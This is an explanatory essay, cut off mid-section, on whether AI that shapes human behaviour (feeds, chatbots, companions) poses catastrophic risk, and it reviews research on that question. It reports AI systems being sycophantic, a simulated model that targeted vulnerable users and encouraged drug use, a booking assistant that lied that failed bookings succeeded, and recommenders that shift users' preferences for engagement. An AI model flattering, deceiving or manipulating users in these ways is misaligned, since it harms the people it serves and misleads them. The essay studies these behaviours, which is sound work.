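# Is AI that shapes human behaviour a near-term catastrophic or black-swan risk?

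## What is being claimed?

Behaviour-shaping AI is any AI system whose outputs change what people believe, feel or do, whether or not anyone intends the change. It includes the software that orders social media feeds, the chatbots that people consult about homework or health, and the chatbots that some people treat as friends or partners. Most writing on extreme danger from AI is about the possibility that people could not control superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Other writers think AI can badly damage a society before superintelligence exists, by changing how the society's members think and act. They think systems can do this without being conscious or smarter than people.

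Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, stated this view in a talk in April 2019. According to the published transcript, *Humane*, he said that technology overwhelms human weaknesses at a "much earlier moment" than the one everyone was watching for, when machines would overtake human strengths. He thought the earlier moment had already come.

Harris used the term "human downgrading" to describe harms including addiction, shortened attention, polarisation and radicalisation. He blamed a combination of social platforms that play on the wish for approval, software that predicts which item will hold each person's attention longest, and the companies that run both and earn their money from attention. He called human downgrading existential because, he argued, problems such as climate change and inequality are growing while people are losing the ability to agree about them and think them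 through. In this version of the claim, AI contributes to catastrophe indirectly, by weakening the response to dangers that come from elsewhere.

Four years later, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2023) extended the argument from social media feeds to chatbots in *AI And The Future Of Humanity*. He argued that AI could threaten the survival of human civilisation through its command of language alone. It would not have to become conscious or learn to move around the physical world, as science fiction assumes, and by April 2023 it had done neither. Harari called language the operating system of every human culture, because money, laws, nations and religions exist through people telling one another about them and believing what they hear. The AI in social media had only chosen among things that people had made, but the new systems could write the stories themselves. They could also form relationships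 with their readers, which in his view moved the contest "from attention to intimacy".

Harari concluded that AI threatens democracy, which he described as a conversation among many people about what to do. He argued that this conversation fails once nobody can tell whether the other party is a person. He compared AI with nuclear arms, calling it a new weapon of mass destruction aimed at "our mental and social world", and wanted governments to stop the public release of powerful new tools until developers had made them safe.

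### Five claims that can come apart

Both talks run several assertions together, and later versions of the argument add more. Taken apart, there are five:

1. AI systems influence people without being conscious.
2. The influence is large and harmful.
3. The harm could reach catastrophic scale.
4. The danger is a black swan, in Nassim Taleb's sense of an event outside normal expectations, with extreme impact, that people explain as predictable only afterwards.
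5. The danger deserves priority over superintelligence.

Hardly anyone disputes that unconscious software influences people, as even a traffic light does. The size of the influence and the harm it does need to be measured separately, since a chatbot could change a great many beliefs and mostly correct them. For the harm to be catastrophic, individual effects would also have to add up across a society, or hit many people at once, faster than people and institutions can repair the damage. A "black swan" is an event people didn't expect, so a very bad harm that they did expect would not be one.

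Unlike the other claims on the list, the priority claim is a comparison. Someone could accept all the others and still put superintelligence first, because it is worse or because early work on it achieves more. The priority claim can also hold without any catastrophe. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay from the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, calls fears of an AI cataclysm "overblown and misdirected" and argues for attention to the slow loss of human skills instead. The essay dismissed disaster scenarios partly because the AI of the time carried out specific tasks and could not plan its way through subordinate goals, and that reason is now dated. The preference for the nearer problem does not depend on it, but is weaker without it.

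Harris and Harari combine the claims differently. Harris implies a ranking of the dangers when he says that everyone had been watching for the wrong moment. Harari comes close to the black-swan claim when he describes the threat as arriving from "a very unexpected direction", but he does not rank the dangers. In the same talk he also warns that AI can produce more powerful AI and could get out of human control.

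These distinctions affect what a piece of evidence can support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks down routes from AI to human extinction and similar outcomes, and argues that support for one step of a route is not support for the whole route. Likewise, an experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds helps show how large the influence is, but provides very little evidence about its effects on civilisation.

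### The systems and their reach

In this argument, most of the influence comes from three kinds of product. One is the recommender system, software that selects and orders what a user sees, usually to maximise a measure such as clicks or time spent. Harris had this kind of AI in mind. By his own figures from 2019, people watched more than a billion hours of YouTube a day, and recommendations accounted for 70 per cent of that viewing. Recommenders had reached enormous audiences well before anyone outside a laboratory was talking to a chatbot.

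General chatbots answer questions, write text and carry out tasks. The best known, ChatGPT, has grown quickly since OpenAI launched it in November 2022. CTV News reports that it had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and that OpenAI later announced it had passed a billion active users. *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, reports OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that weekly users had reached 1.2 billion, or roughly one person in seven worldwide. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report published by DoNews in December 2026 and based on Bloomberg, puts the total still above 1.2 billion, including more than 100 million paying users.

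The company counted these users itself, and a weekly user may have done no more than ask for one recipe. The figure of 1.2 billion indicates how many people an effect could reach, but is not evidence that there is one. It is still a striking number for a single product, because all these people use a small family of models from one developer, so a change to those models can reach a large share of them at once.

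An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companions are hard to count because a general chatbot becomes one when its user treats it as one. Mustafa Suleyman (2025), in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, cites a Harvard Business Review survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which "companionship and therapy" was the most common use. This suggests that people use chatbots for companionship well beyond the apps that advertise it, but a ranking of uses among regular users doesn't show how many people rely on a chatbot for company, or how much of their lives it occupies.

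### Consciousness, real and apparent

Harari's point about consciousness is a good objection to *The Terminator* but a much weaker one to researchers who worry about superintelligence, because their argument does not depend on a conscious machine either.

The best-known illustration is the paper-clip maximiser, a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which the Scientific American essay retells. A sufficiently capable AI system told to make as many paper clips as possible might go to extraordinary lengths for raw materials, destroying factories and causing car accidents. It need not feel anything or dislike people to do this. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that, whatever its final goal, a system may achieve it better with more resources, continued operation and more freedom to act, so these can become useful to it even though nobody chose them as goals. They add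 that the argument is conditional and does not show that every capable AI must seek power. But their central thesis is that catastrophic risk does not require consciousness, hostility or an intention to harm.

So the absence of consciousness does not separate the two dangers, and it is no reason to worry less about superintelligence or more about feeds and chatbots. They differ in how capable the system has to be and how it causes harm. In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, an AI would need capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic competence, together with weak safeguards, to bring about an existential outcome. The harm Harris describes requires only software that can predict which video will keep a particular viewer on the site.

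The routes can overlap. Harari remarks that an AI with command of language doesn't need killer robots, since it "can get humans to pull the trigger". A superintelligence with no body would presumably find the same skill useful. Influence over people could therefore be part of the superintelligence route as well as an alternative to it, and research on one may inform the other.

Harris and Harari's argument does not depend on whether any AI system is or could become conscious. That question is open and contested. It bears on how people should treat machines, since they might have moral obligations to one that could suffer.

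A separate claim concerns people's belief that a machine is conscious. Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI and a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote an essay in August 2025 about "seemingly conscious AI", his term for a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness but is not conscious. He sees no evidence that present systems are conscious, and he borrows the neuroscientist Anil Seth's point that simulating a storm does not make it rain inside the computer. He concludes that the debate about real consciousness is a distraction for now, because people will respond to the signs anyway. He expected that developers could build such a system with existing technology and some that would mature within two or three years.

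In Suleyman's account, the signs would increase influence mainly through memory. A chatbot that recalls earlier conversations seems to be the same someone each time. Accurate recall also makes it look reliable, which may lead the user to trust what it says on other subjects. A system that has followed a person's progress on a task can offer praise that seems meaningful, so people might begin to seek its approval. If it also has a warm manner and makes consistent statements about its own likes and feelings, deleting it could start to feel like a loss. Each step is plausible, but Suleyman qualifies most of them with "could" or "potentially" and offers no measurements. He also runs a business that builds AI assistants, and he regards memory as a desirable feature when developers handle it properly.

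Older cases offer weak evidence for the same claim. In a guest essay for VentureBeat, Gary Grossman, a public relations executive, discusses ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked by simple pattern matching. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist, and people told it things they would not have told anyone else. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, worried that users would attribute understanding to a program that had none. The ELIZA case suggests that people readily confide in machines, though confiding in a program is still quite different from taking its advice.

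Harari relies on a more dramatic case. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that LaMDA, a chatbot he was working on, had become sentient, and he lost his job over it. Harari asks what else AI could lead people to do if it can lead someone to risk his livelihood. The case shows that AI can influence someone this strongly, and that technical knowledge does not always protect against it. But we cannot tell how common such influence is without knowing how many other people talked to LaMDA and did not conclude that it was sentient.

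Apparent consciousness is also relevant to only some systems. It may strengthen the hold of chatbots, especially companions, but nobody supposes that a video feed has feelings, and Harris's argument doesn't use the idea. Suleyman himself worries most about the political effects of apparent consciousness. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he foresees campaigns that extend even to AI citizenship, which he calls a dangerous turn. He expects people to split into camps for and against AI rights, in societies already bitterly divided over identity.

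Nolan (2025), in *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about ‘AI psychosis’*, presented Suleyman's essay in Fortune as a reason to forget "doomsday scenarios". Suleyman partly supports that reading. He says it is simplistic anthropomorphism to fear that deception or runaway self-improvement might emerge without anyone designing for it. Sienicki and Sienicki would presumably reply that unintended strategies don't require a human-like mind, and Suleyman himself says that influence doesn't require one.

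### What would count as a catastrophe

Writers on this subject often use the word "existential", but mean different things by it. Harris means that people are losing the capacity to solve their other problems. In the Scientific American essay, it refers to a danger to what it is to be human, "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". Scholars of extreme risk use the word more narrowly, and how much evidence the argument needs depends on which meaning is intended.

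A catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large, widespread harm, including human extinction. The usual scholarly reference is *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), in which Bostrom and Ćirković acknowledge that the term has no sharp definition. They use it loosely for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion would not qualify, but a pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion would, even if it spared some region of the world. They deliberately leave the definition vague between those points. Baum (2009), reviewing the book, made the upper example the threshold, roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and many readers will know the definition in that form. Laws and company policies set their own thresholds.

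If all the harm fell on ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, 10 million deaths would mean one user in 120, and $10 trillion would mean a loss of about $8,300 per user. The harm might instead spread across many products, build up over years or fall on people who never use AI, so these figures can't test the claim. They do show the scale of harm required, which people often overlook when they reason from "a billion people use it" to "the harm could be catastrophic".

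Many of the harms at issue are not deaths, however, and money is a poor measure of them too. Bostrom and Ćirković's second way of describing severity fits them better. It combines scope (how many people a harm affects) with intensity (how badly it affects each of them). Scope runs from one person to all future generations. Intensity runs from imperceptible, through endurable (significant, but not completely destroying quality of life), to terminal (death, or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life). A global catastrophic risk must be at least global in scope and at least endurable in intensity.

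Harms to minds and institutions can qualify on this scheme. The book counts worldwide tyranny among the possible global catastrophes and Stalinist totalitarianism among the historical ones, and it mentions permanent, extreme mind control as a state that might be worse than death. But a harm can affect everyone and still be too slight to qualify. One of the book's examples is global warming of a thousandth of a degree, which nobody would notice. The same applies if AI moves a billion people's opinions by an amount that none of them could detect, with no further consequences. It therefore matters whether the small effects later fade, cancel out or build on one another.

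An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential risk into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and have no realistic way to get it back. Disempowerment is the outcome closest to the concerns of Harris and Harari. It could happen without a disaster, as people steadily hand over decisions while staying alive and perhaps even growing richer. The loss must be permanent to be existential in this sense, so it does not qualify while people can still take decisions back, replace the system or reform the institutions that rely on it, however much they have delegated.

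Whether the losses described in the Scientific American essay count as catastrophic depends on these definitions. The essay predicts that people will get worse at judging whom to hire or lend to as they make fewer such judgements themselves, and that students will lose the writing assignments that taught them to think critically. It says the species would survive with an impoverished way of living, but does not show that this would be permanent. If the losses spread across most of humanity, they might still be global in scope and endurable in intensity, which would place them in Bostrom and Ćirković's category of catastrophic risk, although they might never show up in a count of deaths or dollars.

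## How can an AI system change what people think and do?

Developers usually train an AI system by adjusting it to raise a chosen score. For a feed the score might be clicks or minutes watched, and for a chatbot it might be people's ratings of its answers. These scores don't measure what happens to the user's beliefs and tastes. If changing the user raises the score, training can favour doing so, whether or not anyone at the company wants that. Feeds and chatbots can both influence people in this way, and chatbots can also do so in conversation, by answering a person's objections or becoming a companion.

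### Engagement over time

A recommender system estimates how likely a person is to click on each available item, shows those with the highest estimates, and learns from what the person does next. The simplest kind is myopic, meaning it optimises only for the next click. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, a training method that maximises the total reward from a sequence of actions, so the system may give up a click now to get more later. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) reported a steep rise in interest in this method, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

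A system of this kind maximises an expected sum of rewards:

E[ r(u₁, x₁) + r(u₂, x₂) + … + r(uₙ, xₙ) ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step, and r is the resulting engagement. The number of steps, n, is the system's horizon, and E is an average over random outcomes. The preferences have a time index because they can change. What the user sees at one step affects the preferences that determine engagement at the next, so the system can also influence those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls this objective "real-time reward" because it scores each step by the user's preferences at that step. The objective has no term for how far those preferences have moved.

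Suppose a feed contains two kinds of item. A user clicks on calm items with probability 0.5, and this never changes. She clicks on provocative items with probability 0.4 at first, but every one she sees raises the probability by 0.1, up to a limit of 0.9. The expected clicks add up as follows:

| Showings so far | Calm items only | Provocative items only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
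| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

A myopic system shows a calm item every time, because the user has a 0.5 chance of clicking on it and a 0.4 chance of clicking on a provocative one. A system that plans over ten showings does better with provocative items. It loses a tenth of a click at the start but is ahead from the fourth showing onwards, and by the end the user clicks on provocative items nine times in ten. To plan this way, the system needs only past data in which clicks on these items rose as people saw more of them, not a concept of provocation or an intention to change anyone.

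The myopic system could also end up choosing provocative items, by accident. If it sometimes shows an item at random to learn more about the user, two provocative items are enough to raise her probability to 0.6, and the system would keep choosing them from then on.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It can do the second without changing anyone's mind. For example, a news site that drives away moderate readers and keeps the extreme ones ends up with a more predictable audience.

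Researchers built a toy simulation of a news site with two effects: seeing a type of article raised readers' interest in it, and readers came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. They then added an outer training loop that ran 20 recommenders side by side and repeatedly replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. With this loop, accuracy rose faster and readers' interests changed more. Among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, those trained with the outer loop also changed readers' interests more than ordinary ones of equal accuracy. The measure of success was the same throughout, so a developer could increase a system's influence over users just by switching to a stronger training method.

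The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues measured how much engagement a recommender gains by planning ahead. The simulated users drifted towards whatever tastes they expected the feed to serve well, a rule taken from economics. The long-horizon recommender earned 7.49 units of engagement and the myopic one 5.71. Judged by the users' original preferences, however, the long-horizon recommender's choices were worth −0.08 and the myopic one's 1.99. The long-horizon system's users were engaging with things that would have had no value to them at the start. When the researchers added penalties for such shifts, that system's score by original preferences rose to 6.21, but its engagement fell by almost 30 per cent to 5.28, a noticeable loss for a company that depends on advertising.

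These results depend on assumptions about how people change. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a system would gain by shifting users, and they caution that real settings may not have this property. People may also get bored, or leave. In their 2024 analysis, Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example of influence that a longer horizon can discourage. A misleading headline gets the next click but reduces the user's trust, and only a system that counts later clicks can register the loss. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues also prove that a longer horizon can encourage influence in a simple case, where the user has two possible states and cannot change back. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than the best available without it, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile.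 The worked example is similar in the long run, with 0.9 clicks per showing after the change and 0.5 without it.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised field experiment on a live platform, which ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from what users did during the campaign and reallocated their feeds between categories of content. The platform became more engaging, and the change outlasted the campaign. This is some evidence that the feedback loop between user and recommender works on real people and can turn a brief nudge into a lasting change. But nobody had trained that recommender to move people towards more profitable tastes, and the experiment does not show that it did.

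The evidence for planned shifts in taste still comes from simulations. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) explains that better evidence is hard to get because live experiments are short and subject to the platforms' policies, while simulations depend on their assumptions. Harris's account of feeds has a sound mechanism, but the mechanism alone doesn't establish how many people a feed has changed, or by how much.

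### Approval

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program trained on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next piece of text (pre-training). Developers then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and usually on human preferences as well. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers and choose the better one, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to score well with that model. This rewards answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

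Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). The assistants gave an argument warmer feedback if the user claimed to like it. When the user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. These models are now old, but they were public products, so these results are evidence about deployed systems.

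The same researchers looked for the cause in 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, though, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

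A modest bias can still grow in training, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when it will in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), where β is the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model originally agrees with a user's false claim in 20 per cent of its answers, and agreement earns one unit more reward than correction. With β equal to 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7, so the model now agrees 40 per cent of the time. Had it originally agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the figure would rise to less than 3 per cent. The bias therefore has little effect on a model that is sure of its facts whatever the user believes, and if corrections earn more than agreement, training reduces sycophancy. In the paper's experiments,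 gaps in reward were common and did shift behaviour. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy rising.

This theory explains how training amplifies a tendency that the model already has. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive points in the training of three open models. It found that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning had largely established sycophancy before preference training, which often added little or nothing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found only local pressure towards agreement in three sets of human comparisons. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate.

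The evidence on where sycophancy comes from is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy. It also reviews an early finding of sycophancy in pre-trained models, which a later check on OpenAI's own base models did not reproduce. The source probably varies with the model and the data. Human approval seems to be one cause, but better raters alone would not remove sycophancy.

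Training a model to win approval could do more harm when the approval comes from its users. Paid raters normally reveal nothing about themselves to the model, but users tell it about their lives, so it can learn which answer will please which person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and simulated users who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. In conversations that resembled therapy, some users rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit such as drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice.

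The obvious safeguards worked badly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish this model from the original, and adding safety data, up to three-quarters of the training mix, made little difference to its behaviour. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking at all.

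Language models played all the users in these experiments, so the results show what training on user feedback can produce, but not how often it does. Companies do train on such feedback. OpenAI says its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew for being too flattering, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sycophancy has appeared many times in deployed systems, but researchers have seen models target susceptible users only in simulation.

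The likely effect on the user is easy to miss because they often keep a false belief or bad plan that another adviser might have corrected, and they may become more confident in it. A second opinion limits the damage if they ask for one.

### Conversation that answers objections

A chatbot can persuade people even if its training never rewarded persuasion. Its training text contains arguments on almost every disputed subject, and preference training makes its answers clear and patient. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that a system may even persuade its users of things its designers did not intend.

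The main difference between a chatbot and a leaflet or advertisement, as a way to persuade someone, is that the person can reply to the chatbot. One person may avoid a vaccine because a relative had a bad reaction to it, and another because he distrusts the manufacturer. Someone writing a leaflet has to guess which worry matters to the reader. A chatbot can ask, answer that worry, and go on to the next one as long as the person keeps replying. People may then give up a belief because they no longer accept their reasons for it, or only because they can't think of another reply. Political campaigns already send volunteers to talk to people on their doorsteps, but that costs a lot and they can't visit everyone, whereas chatbots can hold this kind of personal conversation cheaply.

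An early demonstration came from Cicero, a system Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private before they move. *Artificial Influence* describes how Cicero predicted what the other players meant to do and fitted its messages to those predictions. In 2022 it came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that they had been playing against an AI. The players were real, but the game forced them to make deals, and agreeing to move an army is much easier than giving up a political conviction. Experiments that measure people's opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot provide better evidence, and they don't rely on simulated users either.

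Older research suggests that persuasion has limits. *Artificial Influence* adopts a 1953 framework in which success depends on the communicator's trustworthiness, the emotional force of the message and the audience's existing inclinations. People who seem persuaded may not stay persuaded. A chatbot has considerable control over the message but very little over the audience. The framework also separates an opinion, which is how someone answers a question, from an attitude, which is their inclination to approach or avoid something. *Artificial Influence* regards changes of attitude as more dangerous because they are closer to what people do.

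### Attachment

People see minds in things very easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which viewers watched a film of moving triangles and circles and saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. Fluent language is a much stronger cue, because until recently nearly all of it came from people. Freire and colleagues suggest that people may still see a mind in a system even when they know they are talking to a computer. They also distinguish how a system is designed from how users interpret it. A company decides whether its chatbot has a name, has a voice and talks about its feelings, but some users will see a person in it whatever the company chooses.

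This impression can gradually lead to attachment. The chatbot's manner makes it comfortable to talk to, so the user tells it more. Suleyman argued that its memory of earlier conversations makes the next one feel like part of a continuing relationship. It is available at any hour, has no troubles of its own, and will stay on the same subject for as long as the user wants. The user comes back more often and takes its suggestions as seriously as a friend's.

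Some companies train for part of this directly. According to *Artificial Influence*, the makers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft in Asia, optimised it for the number of conversational turns in a session. In the company's own study, it averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text messages between people. This is the same engagement objective used for feeds, applied to a relationship. Xiaoice had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Long sessions don't prove attachment, but its chief executive said that users commonly suspected there was a real person behind it. *Artificial Influence* also cites a study of Replika, a companion app, in which users moved fairly quickly to sharing intimate details, and one called the chatbot a "wife kind of thing".

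Some users of deployed chatbots have become attached to them. The evidence comes from company statistics and interviews with people who chose to use a companion chatbot, so it cannot show how many users become attached or whether the chatbot caused their need for it. Chatbots also have technical limits. Replika had no long-term memory in 2023, and Freire and colleagues note that a chatbot's accuracy can decline over a long conversation.

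What a company might do with an attached user is more speculative. *Artificial Influence* describes a hypothetical virtual partner that answers "What should I get for dinner?" with the name of a restaurant that has paid for the mention. After a political debate, the same partner might ask what the user thought and then cast doubt on one of the candidates. In a real case, Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient through long private conversations with it, but Google had not tried to bring this about.

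### Persuasion, help and manipulation

Not all of this influence is bad. Teachers and therapists try to change people, and a chatbot that did their work well would have to change people too. Krueger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it.

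In some cases the difference is clear. The simulated booking assistant's lie worked only because the user could not see that the booking had failed, whereas a sound argument still works on someone who can see exactly how it is meant to persuade them. We can therefore test an influence by asking whether it would still work if the person understood it. But this test gives no clear answer when people know what is going on and respond anyway, as they do with clickbait or with a companion they know is a program.

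Asking whether the user is satisfied afterwards is not a reliable test either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first showing counts as −100, because Bob still objects, and each later one counts as +100. A system that looks at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, and Bob will be pleased afterwards because the influence changed what he wants. They add that the same numbers could describe influence that seems welcome, such as leading Bob to love exercise he once hated. The mathematics alone therefore can't distinguish manipulation from help.

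Holding the system to the user's original wishes has the opposite problem, because those wishes can be wrong. A therapy chatbot that kept to a patient's first preferences might keep encouraging his unhealthy thoughts. Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, under which a system may influence a person only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no system. This rule is safe, but in Bob's case it doesn't allow the system to do anything.

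The means of influence therefore have to be judged case by case, which is easier for a conversation than for a feed. In a conversation, someone can point out a false statement or a hidden motive. In the worked example, every item in the feed could have been true and openly labelled, and the user chose each click herself. Her taste changed because of how the system selected the items, and she could not see that selection and had no chance to reject it.

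## How much do AI systems move beliefs, votes and spending?

The best evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to different feeds or conversation partners and then compare the groups' answers. If the groups are large enough, any difference between them very probably comes from the feed or the conversation. Most of the results here are in points on a 0-to-100 scale, where people rate how far they agree with a policy or how warmly they feel towards a party. These are averages, so a five-point shift may mean that some people changed their minds a great deal and most didn't change at all.

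### Feeds

In a large experiment during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first. The switch changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or on polarisation (Guess and colleagues, 2023, as summarised in Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*). This seemed to be strong evidence against Harris's account of what feeds do to people.

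Two later experiments on X did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested one kind of content instead of a whole algorithm. Affective polarisation is hostility towards supporters of the other party, rather than disagreement with their policies. The researchers built a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes in each participant's feed. The extension moved those posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. It did not remove any posts (Stanford University, 2025).

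The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports a ten-day experiment on 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. People who then saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1.

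Piccardi and colleagues compare each two-degree shift with about three years of change in how Americans feel about the opposing party, which makes it sound dramatic. But the first group's shift came after it lost 91 per cent of its exposure to hostile posts, which had made up about a tenth of the average feed. Removing the rest may not add much, at least within a week. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions after the experiment.

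The intervention had no significant effect on time spent on X, reposts or likes. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones. So a system that maximises engagement might promote hostility mainly by promoting political posts, and a platform could perhaps reduce the hostility without losing many clicks.

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own feed algorithm. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. They paid active American users to stay on one or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, which let the researchers study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

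Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), which is usually considered small. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these views.

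The researchers attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them more conservative posts and more posts from political activists, while posts from news organisations fell from 27 to 11 per cent of the feed. Some people began to follow the conservative activists they had discovered. A chronological feed still includes posts from followed accounts, so these activists' posts keep appearing after the algorithm is switched off. The users in the 2020 experiment had also been on an algorithmic feed before it began, so the null result may show only that a few months without an algorithm do not undo its earlier effects.

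This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they want to control what they see. The platforms and their owners also differ, and X's algorithm in 2023 promoted one side more than the other. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might not change average opinion.

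Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in the outcomes measured. Neither switch on X had a detectable effect on party loyalty or on hostility towards the other party, which agrees with the Meta result. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift more quickly than deeper political identities. Piccardi and colleagues changed hostility, but they manipulated hostile posts directly. Switching a whole feed changes its entertainment, news and politics at once, so any effect on hostility is likely to be more diffuse.

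Leaving a platform is a stronger test. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In another, during the 2020 election, participants who deactivated reported a lower net vote for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Together, these experiments are good evidence that feeds can change political opinions, but the changes are modest, and none of the experiments on X followed people for longer than two months.

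### Conversations with voters

Even a fixed message written by AI can persuade people, though conversations with AI have larger effects. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that fixed messages were persuasive in three experiments with 4,829 people, on subjects as divisive as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. After three rounds of messages, support for the favoured candidate had risen by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who opposed the candidate than among existing supporters.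 Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect exceeded ten points, perhaps because few people had a settled opinion about it.

Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The chatbot effect is larger than the usual effect of an advertisement, but it is a shift in how strongly people support a candidate, which does not always change their vote. A Harris supporter who moves from 10 to 13 on a scale of support for Trump will still vote for Harris.

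### What makes a chatbot persuasive

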